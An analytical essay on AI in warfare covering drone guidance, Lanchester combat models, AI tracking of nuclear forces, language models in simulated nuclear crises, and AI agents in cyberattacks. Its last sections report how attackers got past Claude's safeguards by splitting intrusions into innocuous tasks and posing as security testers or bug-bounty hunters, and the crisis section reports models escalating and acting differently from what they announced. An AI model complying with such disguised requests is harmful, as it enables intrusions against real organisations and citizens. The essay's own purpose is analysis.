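Both accounts could describe the same attack. For example, an officer might send a drone to a road that only Russian army lorries use, where its software selects which lorry to hit and therefore which driver is killed. Some target selection by machines therefore probably happens already, within limits that people set on the place and type of target. Drones that roam freely and decide what counts as a target do not appear to be in regular use, although *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes a race to build them.

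True swarms are not known to be in regular use either, though large launches are easy to mistake for them. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type long-range drones in December 2025, about two-fifths of them decoys, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). A large launch can overwhelm air defences even if each drone only follows a preset route.

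Limited power is one reason tracking came first. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculated that a drone carrying an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip and a spare battery could run the chip for roughly ten seconds. Software for a small drone has to run on hardware that uses far less power.

### Hit rates and costs

The most quoted hit rates come from a CSIS report, which put them at 10–20% for manually flown drones and 70–80% for drones that can steer themselves to the target. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* repeats the report's summary of this as a three- or four-fold improvement, which is right only if the manual rate is at the top of its range. The midpoints of the two ranges, 15% and 75%, give a five-fold improvement.

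The manual hit rate is also in doubt. In the summer of 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that it had fallen to 30–50%, a figure repeated in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. If that is the right baseline, guidance multiplies the hit rate by 1.4 to 2.7. The two estimates may cover different months, units or targets. Nobody seems to have published a fair test, which would send both kinds of drone against similar targets, under similar jamming and with equally good pilots.

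Such a test would be hard to run at the front because the jamming that makes guidance useful also cuts off the video that would show a hit. In 2024 a Ukrainian vendor that had sold more than 15,000 copies of its guidance software told the Christian Science Monitor that it could not always confirm strikes. It was certain of three destroyed tanks and many strikes on logistics targets. At Borysivka the crew knew the result only because a second drone was filming.

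The best evidence that autonomous guidance matters comes from individual attacks. A pilot known as Mex told Reuters in November 2025 that without it he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. The manual hit rate may be close to zero when jamming protects the target well, while a good pilot may not need help to hit an unprotected target. The average improvement therefore depends on the mix of targets. A doubling of the hit rate is plausible, but a five-fold improvement across the whole front would need better evidence.

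Guidance would lower the cost per hit even if it only doubled the hit rate. Suppose an FPV drone costs $500, which is in the usual range, and a guidance module adds $50, roughly the reported price of one Ukrainian model. Manual drones would cost about $3,300 per hit at a 15% hit rate and $1,250 at 40%. Guided drones that hit 75% of the time would cost about $730 per hit.

Davis estimated that more than 130 FPV drones could be built for the price of one Javelin, the American anti-tank missile. He reasoned that if one in ten drones succeeded, they would have 13 times the Javelin's effect. This comparison favors the drones, because a tank often survives an FPV hit. But even if every Javelin destroyed a tank and drones needed three hits to destroy one, the drones would destroy about four tanks for the price of one missile.

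### How much of the killing drones do

Ukraine's armed forces counted 35,351 Russian casualties in March 2026 and attributed 96% of them to drones, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia suffers ‘record’ soldier casualties as Ukraine ups drone production*. Oleksiy Melnyk, a former Ukrainian defence official, told the Kyiv Independent that drones caused 70–80% of Russian casualties. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, said drones caused 65% of Russian battlefield deaths in 2024, the Odessa Journal reported.

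Part of the difference may be real growth in the use of drones, and part probably comes from how people count. Drones film their own attacks, unlike mortar shells, so a tally that relies on video will overstate the role of drones. Ukraine also has an interest in high numbers. Its drone commander, Robert Brovdi, reported 156,735 Russians killed or wounded by drones from December 2025 to April 2026. Its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, put the toll of the drone campaign at 167,000 from the start of 2026 to 22 June, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Over 800,000 Russian Military Targets* (2026). Both figures work out at about 30,000 a month, but the agreement adds little confidence if both men used the same military records.

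Drones also account for a large share of reported Ukrainian casualties. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, relayed data from an unnamed medical facility near the city of Pokrovsk, where FPV attacks along roads caused 70% of injuries to soldiers and civilians. This figure comes from one facility and excludes people who died before reaching it. Still, drones account for well over half of casualties in all of these sources, so it is safe to say that they cause most casualties, though the 96% figure is much less certain.

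None of these figures measures AI's effect. According to VTC News, drones under full human control were still very numerous and caused most of the casualties. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that drones with AI guidance had made up about 0.5% of Ukraine's drone purchases before 2025, and that Bondar thought the military wanted them to make up at least half that year. The article predicted "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if half the drones hit four times as often and the other half don't improve, the average hit rate rises to only two and a half times its previous level. The rest of the increase would have to come from buying more drones, which needs factories rather than AI.

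A few attacks have involved no infantry on the Ukrainian side. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade announced that it had carried out an assault near Lyptsi, in the north-east, using only ground robots and drones. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its robots and drones. Both accounts come from the units that took part, and there is no reliable independent count of such attacks. People controlled the machines from a distance, so these assaults show that a commander can sometimes take a position without risking soldiers at the front, but not that machines can plan and fight a battle.

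### RAND's argument for numbers

RAND, an American research organisation that advises the US military, has argued more generally that AI will favour large forces of cheap machines. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette et al. (2026) examined how AI could affect the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber attack and cyber defence. They thought AI could help the side that hides and, in time, those who defend computer networks.

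They expected militaries to keep the present compromise on command, in which senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, because each knows things that the other doesn't. They advised the American military to use AI in ways that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

The team's argument for quantity starts with the cost of putting a person in an aircraft. A robotic fighter needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. The team estimated that a robot similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. They used equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 to judge whether greater numbers would make up for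 lower quality.

Let *R* be the number of costly units on one side and *G* the number of cheap units on the other. Each costly unit destroys cheap ones at a rate *r*, and each cheap unit destroys costly ones at a rate *g*. If everybody can aim at a chosen enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=-gG, \qquad \frac{dG}{dt}=-rR$$

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that $rR^2-gG^2$ stays constant during the battle, so the side whose term is larger at the start wins a fight to the finish. Under this result, known as Lanchester's square law, doubling the effectiveness of each unit doubles a side's strength, while doubling the number of units quadruples it.

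If 100 costly units face 950 cheap ones, each costly unit must be $(950/100)^2$, or about 90, times as effective as a cheap one for the fight to be even. The ratio is squared because each costly unit has, on average, 9.5 enemies shooting at it and must also destroy 9.5 enemies.

The result changes if neither side can aim. Artillery crews who fire blindly into a wood hit more tanks if the wood contains more tanks, so a side's losses now depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

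$$\frac{dR}{dt}=-gRG, \qquad \frac{dG}{dt}=-rRG$$

Now $rR-gG$ stays constant, which is the linear law, and the costly units need to be only 9.5 times as effective to break even. If they are 50 times as effective, the cheap side still wins under the square law, with about 630 units left, but under the linear law the costly side wins and keeps 81 of its 100.

The square law fits when units can see and reach any enemy and switch to another as soon as one is destroyed. The linear law fits blind fire into an area, or a series of duels, as in a narrow pass where only a few fighters can meet at a time. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes a mixed case in which attackers fire into an area while the defenders aim. MacKay's *Lanchester combat models* concludes from such a case that a force should shoot from scattered, hidden positions so that the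 enemy has to fire blind. A small force that hides well can therefore take away much of a larger one's advantage.

RAND's historical example is the Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War, which was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D. By the square law, three times as many P-51Ds would have matched it. RAND thought a nine-fold advantage was about the most any side could hope for against a sophisticated opponent.

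ScienceBlog illustrates the finding with a battle between 300 jets and 950 simpler drones. If each jet has nine times the quality of a drone, the drones win narrowly. If each jet cost as much as a J-20 and each drone as much as RAND's robot, the drone side would also have spent about a third less, whereas winning by numbers used to mean spending more. But under the linear law the drones would lose badly, because they outnumber the jets by only a little over three to one.

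### Why the square law fits FPV drones badly

RAND's robots shoot at an enemy and then look for another. An FPV drone destroys itself in the attack, so it can hit only once, like a shell. If 950 such drones attack 100 vehicles, a 15% hit rate gives about 140 hits and a 75% rate gives about 710. Twice as many drones would give twice as many hits, as long as there were targets left and the defences didn't change.

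Davis prefers equations that Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, developed for ships firing salvos of missiles. Defences can stop up to a certain number of missiles in each salvo, and the rest hit. If the guns around a supply depot can stop 20 drones in one attack, 30 drones attacking together will score ten hits. The guns would stop all 30 if they came in three separate attacks of ten. Under these conditions, a weaker force that fires first can destroy a stronger one that is concentrated in a few places.

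Davis concluded that soldiers need to spread out while enemy drones can reach them, and to gather only after suppressing those drones. Lanchester's advice to concentrate still holds at that point, but only briefly. An attacker needs to gather troops to take a village, and a defender needs to gather them to stop a determined assault. Drones make gathering dangerous for both, which complicates any claim about the offence-defence balance.

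### Whether the weaker side gains

Ukraine looks like the best evidence that cheap drones help the weak, but it is weak only in comparison with Russia. It can produce about four million drones a year, has foreign money, and has engineers who can work closely with soldiers at the front. Russia invaded with superior numbers, and Fortune (2026) credits Western aid and new drones with neutralising that advantage. Ukraine also appeared to be innovating faster than Russia by the spring of 2026.

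Most weak states can't produce drones on this scale. Russia launched about 301,000 FPV drones in June 2026, according to Euromaidan Press, and Ukraine launched about 50% more. At that rate, Ukraine uses the 950 drones in the Lanchester example in an hour and a half. If numbers decide such wars, the advantage should go to whoever has the most factories. Davis asks what will happen when China starts to mass-produce military drones. This would probably be bad for its smaller neighbours.

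Drone production is also limited by the supply of parts. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian AI Drones Revolutionize Combat* reports that China stopped sending drone components to Ukraine and that Ukrainian firms found other suppliers in Europe, the United States and elsewhere. It also claims that at least 70% of Ukrainian drones are built entirely in Ukraine, which is hard to believe if "entirely" includes motors, cameras and chips. The embargo did not stop Ukraine from building drones, but a country without rich allies might not have found new suppliers so quickly.

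Defenders adapt too. Better jammers won't stop a drone that no longer needs its radio link, so defenders need other methods. Dummy vehicles can fool the image software, as Maksym Savanevskyi discussed on the Ukrainian site LB.ua in October 2026. Interceptor drones can ram the attackers, and nets over roads work regardless of how good the software is. These countermeasures all cost money, but because of them, a high hit rate one year may not last into the next.

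Russia has adapted as well. It followed Ukraine in creating a separate branch for drones (Forces News, 2026) and is developing its own AI guidance. Its drones attack the roads that supply Ukrainian troops. Near Pokrovsk, these attacks forced some soldiers to carry supplies on foot. Russian commanders also replaced massed assaults with infiltration by small groups. In 2025 Russia occupied 31–34% more territory than in 2024, with slightly fewer casualties, according to Euromaidan Press. Russian gains shrank again in the spring of 2026. Drones have slowed Russian advances and caused very heavy Russian casualties, but each side has copied or worked around the other's advantages within a year or two.

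Large militaries may still be slow to adopt autonomous drones, which would give weaker opponents some time. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks that the Pentagon must overcome before it can use AI widely. A small army with an urgent need and fewer procurement rules may move faster. Ukraine did, but the war forced it to move quickly.

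Unlike states, armed groups rarely have to hold a front, so they can manage with a few hundred drones. Islamic State was already dropping grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Iraq in 2016 without any AI guidance. Onboard guidance reduces the skill such a group needs and makes its drones less vulnerable to jamming. Some Ukrainian AI-guided systems require only 30 minutes of operator training, according to the Euromaidan Press article that reported the CSIS hit rates. RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* lists the empowerment of non-state groups as a concern, which is not evidence that it has happened.

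Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 is the closest thing to a test of what a small force could do. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, agents reportedly smuggled dozens of FPV drones into Russia on trucks, and the drones destroyed or damaged as many as 41 aircraft, causing an estimated $2 billion to $7 billion in damage. Ukraine says AI guided some of the drones after they lost contact with their pilots. A well-funded armed group could afford the drones but would have much more trouble with the rest of the operation, which reportedly took a national intelligence service a year and a half to plan.

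## Finding hidden nuclear forces

The aircraft that Ukraine's drones hit in June 2025 stood in the open at known bases, but nuclear powers hide part of their arsenals so that they could still retaliate after a surprise attack. As long as a country has this second-strike capability, attacking it first would be suicidal. An AI system that could find all of a major power's hidden weapons would therefore change the balance of power far more than Maven or target lock has. No state appears to have such a system, and there are good reasons to doubt that weak AI can provide one. But governments may act out of fear of such a system long before anyone builds it.

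### Submarines and mobile launchers

A missile silo can't move, so its owner has to rely on thick concrete or on launching before the enemy's missiles land. Submarines and mobile launchers survive by hiding. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment compared national arsenals in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The United States has silos, bombers and submarines, while Britain has only submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on large lorries, which can hide under nets and bridges or in tunnels. The United States has none because the public would not tolerate them.

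Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Shipping is making the oceans noisier while engineers make submarines quieter, and nuclear submarines are now so hard to hear that they sometimes collide. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses a single one has probably gained nothing.

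An attacker could also try to cut the communications that carry a launch order, or shoot down missiles fired in retaliation. But most of the dispute about AI concerns finding the weapons.

### How AI could combine weak clues

Suppose a country has 100 launchers on its roads among a million other lorries. A program that searches satellite images recognises 99% of the launchers, but it also mistakes 1% of the other lorries for launchers. It reports 99 real launchers and about 10,000 false ones, so its list is useless for planning an attack. Suppose a second program detects military radio signals with the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first program's. If the attacker counts only the vehicles that both programs report, about 98 real launchers remain and the false reports fall to about 100.

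This is the main reason to expect AI to help. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, drones could watch the roads continuously while algorithms combined the drones' pictures with other intelligence, quickly enough to follow launchers almost in real time. But decoys make the calculation above wrong, because a fake launcher with a warm engine and a radio transmitter fools both programs, so the second no longer removes the first one's mistakes.

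The attacker also has to hit the launcher before it moves away. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that a missile fired on a low path from a submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. In that time, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can move almost 7 kilometres, so it could be anywhere within about 140 square kilometres. Roads narrow this down, but the attacker would still have to update the missile's target in flight or use several warheads on each launcher.

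At sea, AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic detectors that sense a steel hull, and radar satellites that look for the faint wake of a submerged submarine. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s because they were noisy and had to use such passages. Soviet submarines were therefore vulnerable for a time, but this did not cause a nuclear war.

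Covering the open ocean is much harder. Underwater drones have limited endurance and can't send messages far without giving themselves away. Sensors in waters near Russia or China would be exposed to sabotage, and a navy can mislead listeners by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Better software can pick out a faint signal, but only if a sensor recorded it. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

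Pimpale is more optimistic about finding submarines. He points to radar satellites, which can detect wakes in certain conditions, and to lasers, which can detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. But he accepts that both would give only momentary positions, so an attacker would need underwater drones to track a submarine afterwards.

### How many launchers would survive

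Finding most of the launchers isn't enough. If each of *N* launchers has the same chance *p* of being found and destroyed, and the outcomes are independent, then

$$\text{expected survivors}=N(1-p), \qquad P(\text{none survive})=p^N$$

At a 90% success rate, about 10 of 100 launchers survive on average, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 38,000. At 99%, one survives on average, and the chance that none does is 37%. To be 95% sure of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95%, or one miss in 2,000 attempts.

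The attacker must also destroy each launcher after finding it. If it finds 99% of the launchers and its missiles destroy 99% of those, it destroys 98% overall, and the chance of leaving none falls to 13%. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, thought that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could deter an attack.

The results change a lot if the launchers tend to survive or be destroyed together. Suppose one camouflage trick either fools the attacker's software completely or doesn't work at all. The average success rate and the expected number of survivors stay the same, but the survivors now come from a few attacks that fail completely.

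| Success rate per launcher | Expected survivors out of 100 | Chance of none, independent errors | Chance of none, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 90% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99.9% |

A mixture of the two is more realistic. Suppose the system usually destroys 99.9% of the launchers, but there is a 5% chance that the defender has a countermeasure that cuts this to about 82%. On average, the system still destroys 99% of the launchers. The chance that none survive is now 86%, but if the countermeasure works, about 18 survive.

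Shared errors therefore make a first strike look more tempting in theory, but the attacker would struggle to know how likely a shared failure is. It could rehearse by tracking the launchers in peacetime, but a system with a 14% chance of failing completely would still pass 20 independent rehearsals in a row about one time in 20. The defender may also save its best decoys for a real war, in which case no rehearsal would test them.

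### Lieber and Press on easier counterforce

A counterforce attack targets the enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that such attacks are becoming easier. They warned in 2006, and again in 2023, that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*.

Countries have protected their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening and hiding them. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that missiles had become accurate enough to destroy hardened weapons, and that better sensors were making hidden ones easier to find. It attributed these changes to computers in general.

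Accuracy matters so much because the distance at which a blast can crush a target grows only with the cube root of its explosive power. If a missile lands twice as close to a silo, a warhead one-eighth as powerful can destroy it. Smaller warheads produce less fallout, and Pimpale estimates that a future counterforce strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. Leaders who would never kill millions might consider such a strike.

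The case that nuclear forces are vulnerable is strongest for silos, because an attacker already knows where they are. For hidden weapons, it depends on the attacker's sensors and the size of the arsenal. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher and failures are independent, a country with 20 launchers has an 82% chance of losing all of them, while a country with 300 has a 5% chance. Better tracking would therefore threaten small nuclear powers first, and the countries with the satellites and missiles to exploit it are already the strongest.

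Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn held workshops with nuclear and AI specialists for their 2018 RAND paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* The specialists disagreed sharply. Some thought AI would not become good enough at tasks such as finding hidden forces to matter, others feared any use of AI in nuclear decisions, and a third group worried most that adversaries would deceive or hack the AI. Geist and Lohn concluded that AI could undermine deterrence by 2040 even if no machine controlled a weapon, because a state might doubt that its forces would survive an attack. They also thought AI could make war less likely if it gave leaders more accurate information about each other.

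### AI as a tool for hiding

The defender can use AI too, as Geist and Marjory Blumenthal argued in *Military Deception* (RAND, 2019; first published on War on the Rocks). They proposed "fog of war machines", programs that plan deception automatically. For example, an army could broadcast fake radio traffic so realistic that neither the enemy's analysts nor its software could make sense of what its sensors recorded.

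Software that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison. The defender can keep those examples scarce. It can also add the flaws typical of fakes to its real signals, so that the enemy discards the genuine signals.

Burdette and his colleagues at RAND, including Geist, developed the idea in their 2026 report. They expected AI to help the side that hides, even against an enemy with far more sensors and computers. According to ScienceBlog, the software would direct large numbers of decoys, schedule movements during gaps in satellite coverage, and sometimes reveal real forces to confuse the enemy further.

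Part of the argument is mathematical. If three sensors each report ten vehicles, there are about 13 trillion ways to match up the reports. Computer scientists call the general problem NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. But approximate methods often work well in practice, and an approximate answer may be good enough for bombing supply depots. The argument is stronger for a nuclear first strike, because the attacker must not miss anything and the defender can deliberately create hard cases.

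Other militaries expect a contest between hiding and finding. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* describes AI as better and much faster than people at finding things in clutter, but easy to fool. Chinese forces are practising against deception. Defense One (2025) reported that a Chinese drone regiment added fake targets to its drills in 2023, and that a 2024 Chinese study described how underwater vehicles could recognise and ignore acoustic decoys.

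The side hiding nuclear forces still seems to have the advantage, because a decoy needs to work only once. But the 2018, 2019 and 2026 RAND works share an author, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. The 2026 report also covers war in general and includes no test against real launchers or submarines.

### The dispute since 2025

Recent arguments have mostly been about systems more capable than weak AI. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) asked whether AGI would end the nuclear deterrence that has kept the great powers from all-out war. The political scientist James Fearon answered no in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

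Fearon thought that even AGI would not enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against its missiles. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody can test them realistically. The nuclear power can also use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its computers from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. If he is right about AGI, weak AI can't do either task.

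Pimpale argues that counterforce is physically possible but has been too expensive. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster than its rival could build new missiles and decoys.

His own figures don't fully support this. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI eliminated that spending, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require cutting production costs by 70–80%, even though the companies would still have to pay for metal, fuel and test sites. In his illustration, the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it stops still costs $1 million. A tenfold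 fall would only bring the interceptor's cost down to that of the missile.

Countermeasures work only if the defender can introduce them in time, and nuclear forces change slowly. America began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). A sudden advance in tracking could therefore leave a country exposed for years, although it could introduce decoys and new patrol routes much faster than new submarines.

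Whether AI can expose hidden nuclear forces depends largely on how fast it improves. Pimpale's scenario would become much more plausible if one country automated most of its scientists' and engineers' work before its rivals did, but AI that could do this would be close to a general system. Weak AI can improve image recognition, sonar analysis and underwater drones. These improvements could endanger a small or badly hidden arsenal, but they are unlikely to expose every Russian or American submarine at once.

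### Why fear could be enough

An attacker needs to be almost certain that it has found its enemy's nuclear weapons before it strikes first, but the enemy has reason to act on a moderate suspicion that they have been found. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system's list of the locations of every Chinese nuclear weapon. A sensible president would doubt it, and that doubt protects China. But China's leaders can't be sure that the president would be sensible, or that the system doesn't work.

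The obvious response to better tracking is to build more weapons. If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each launcher, going from 100 launchers to 300 cuts the chance of losing them all from 37% to 5%. Even if the new launchers are only for retaliation, the rival sees an arsenal three times as large and may respond with more missiles and sensors. Both countries could spend heavily even if the tracking system never works.

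The defender could also decide to launch as soon as its radars indicate an attack, before any missile lands. This protects the weapons but makes a false alarm much more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that states in this position would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) repeats the concern. It accepts that Fearon may be right about the technology, but says that unjustified worries could still make states quick to fire in a crisis.

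Pre-emption is the most dangerous response. A government that expects to lose its deterrent next year may prefer to fight now, or to attack the laboratories and data centres that give its rival the lead. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage each warned that a state might attack because it believed its deterrent was about to fail.

This argument is about incentives and would be hard to confirm from events. A country that builds more missiles may instead be reacting to missile defences, accurate conventional weapons or a rival's larger arsenal. An early attack would also risk the nuclear retaliation that deters attacks now, so most governments would probably try almost everything else first. They would be more likely to build more missiles and adopt faster launch procedures.

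### AI in warning systems

Whether or not AI can find submarines, it could also affect nuclear risk if leaders rely on it to warn them of an attack. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system gave a false alarm of incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was wrong and reported a malfunction. The system didn't use machine learning, but the case shows how much can depend on one person's willingness to doubt a computer.

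Another weakness of a modern warning program is that engineers would have to train it on simulations, because there are no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack. An enemy might also be able to hack or deceive it. If officers came to trust the program after years without a mistake, an officer in Petrov's position might not question a false alarm. At Minab, staff wrongly expected software to catch outdated intelligence, and they had more time than a warning officer would.

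Better software could also recognise a false alarm that older software would miss. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, people tend to trust new technology too much at first and may later trust it too little, even when it works better than they think. The same article suggests that countries confident in their second-strike capability have little reason to take dangerous risks with AI. A country that fears losing its weapons might automate more. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, could pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the general staff.

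American policy in 2022 required a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. An officer who had four minutes to approve a machine's conclusion would satisfy the principle but might not add much judgement.

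### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders might also ask a language model for advice during a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two 2024 studies of how models behave when they play the leaders themselves. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave a crisis between the United States and China to both models and national security experts, and the models were significantly more aggressive. The models' choices also changed a lot when the scenario's wording changed.

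Payne, of King's College London, ran a longer simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do, and secretly chose an action that could differ from the announced one. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

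The simulation also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was unintended.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. Nuclear threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme choices.

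GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. It was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but with a deadline it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. In one of these, it was restrained for 18 turns, then ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, but an accident turned them into all-out war.

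The rules explain some of this aggression. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. Nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose the highest level in the same turn. A real president would not consider it a victory to win a province and lose three cities. The models may have been playing the game well rather than showing what they would advise in reality.

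Payne's study also had no human players, so the 95% figure can't show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. Lamparth's study did include people, but it tested older models. The deadlines in Payne's study were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to GPT-5.2's change in behavior. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding and that newer models may behave differently.

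Payne also notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A better test of models as advisers would give teams of experienced officials the same crisis with and without a model's help, and compare their choices. Payne's results still suggest testing models under deadlines, since real nuclear crises usually have them. A defence ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a time limit would have concluded that it was cautious.

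## Cyberattacks carried out by AI agents

Language models only chose moves in Payne's war games, but in cyberattacks they already do much of the work. They act as AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run a program, read the result and decide what to do next. Hackers have automated parts of their work for decades. The dispute is over how much agents add, and whether they help attackers more than network defenders.

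### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose a thief wants a hotel chain's guest records. The thief first looks for the chain's internet-connected computers and the software they run, then finds a way in, such as a flaw in the booking website or an employee's stolen password. The first computer the thief gets into rarely holds the records, so the thief collects more passwords there and uses them to reach other machines, which security specialists call lateral movement. Finally, the thief finds the database, copies it and sorts through the copy for anything valuable.

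Ordinary software already helps with most of the work in a cyberattack. A scanner, for example, can check thousands of computers for known flaws in an afternoon. Someone then has to read the results and decide what to try next. A large intrusion takes hundreds of such decisions, and AI agents can now make most of them.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

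The group built its own software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The software divided each attack into small jobs, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing a client's defences.

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours mapping a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A person then took two to ten minutes to read the findings and approve the attack. Later, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person took five to twenty minutes to decide what to keep. People also chose the targets and approved the use of stolen passwords.

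Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. This figure is easy to misread, because a scanner also does nearly all the work when measured by the number of messages it sends. The number of hackers the group would have needed without Claude would be more useful. Anthropic wrote that agents can do the work of entire teams, but it gave no number, and it did not say how long the group took to build its software.

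Claude also made the attackers' work harder at times. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its claims.

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which had the logs but also sells Claude as a tool for defenders. Its report names no victims and lists no technical traces that other companies could look for on their own networks. Outside researchers doubted that Claude had acted as autonomously as the report claimed. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else does. Anthropic is a good source on what Claude did because it had the logs, but it is a weaker source on who was behind the campaign and how much damage it caused.

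The group mostly used security tools that anyone can download. Anthropic concluded that such attacks could spread quickly, because a less skilled group would not have to invent anything. The use of existing tools also means that Claude mainly made familiar methods faster, at least in this case.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

*Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (Expert Insights, 2026) describes an attack on the Mexican government that the Israeli security startup Gambit Security investigated. From late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, an attacker using Claude got into at least nine public bodies and took 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million citizen records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, which means many of them must appear more than once.

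The attacker who breached nine Mexican government agencies told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker then had Claude find flaws, write code to exploit them and work out how to automate the data theft. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. The attacker had posed as part of a bug bounty programme, in which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws. Claude Code issued about 75% of the commands sent to government computers, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and did some of the work by hand.

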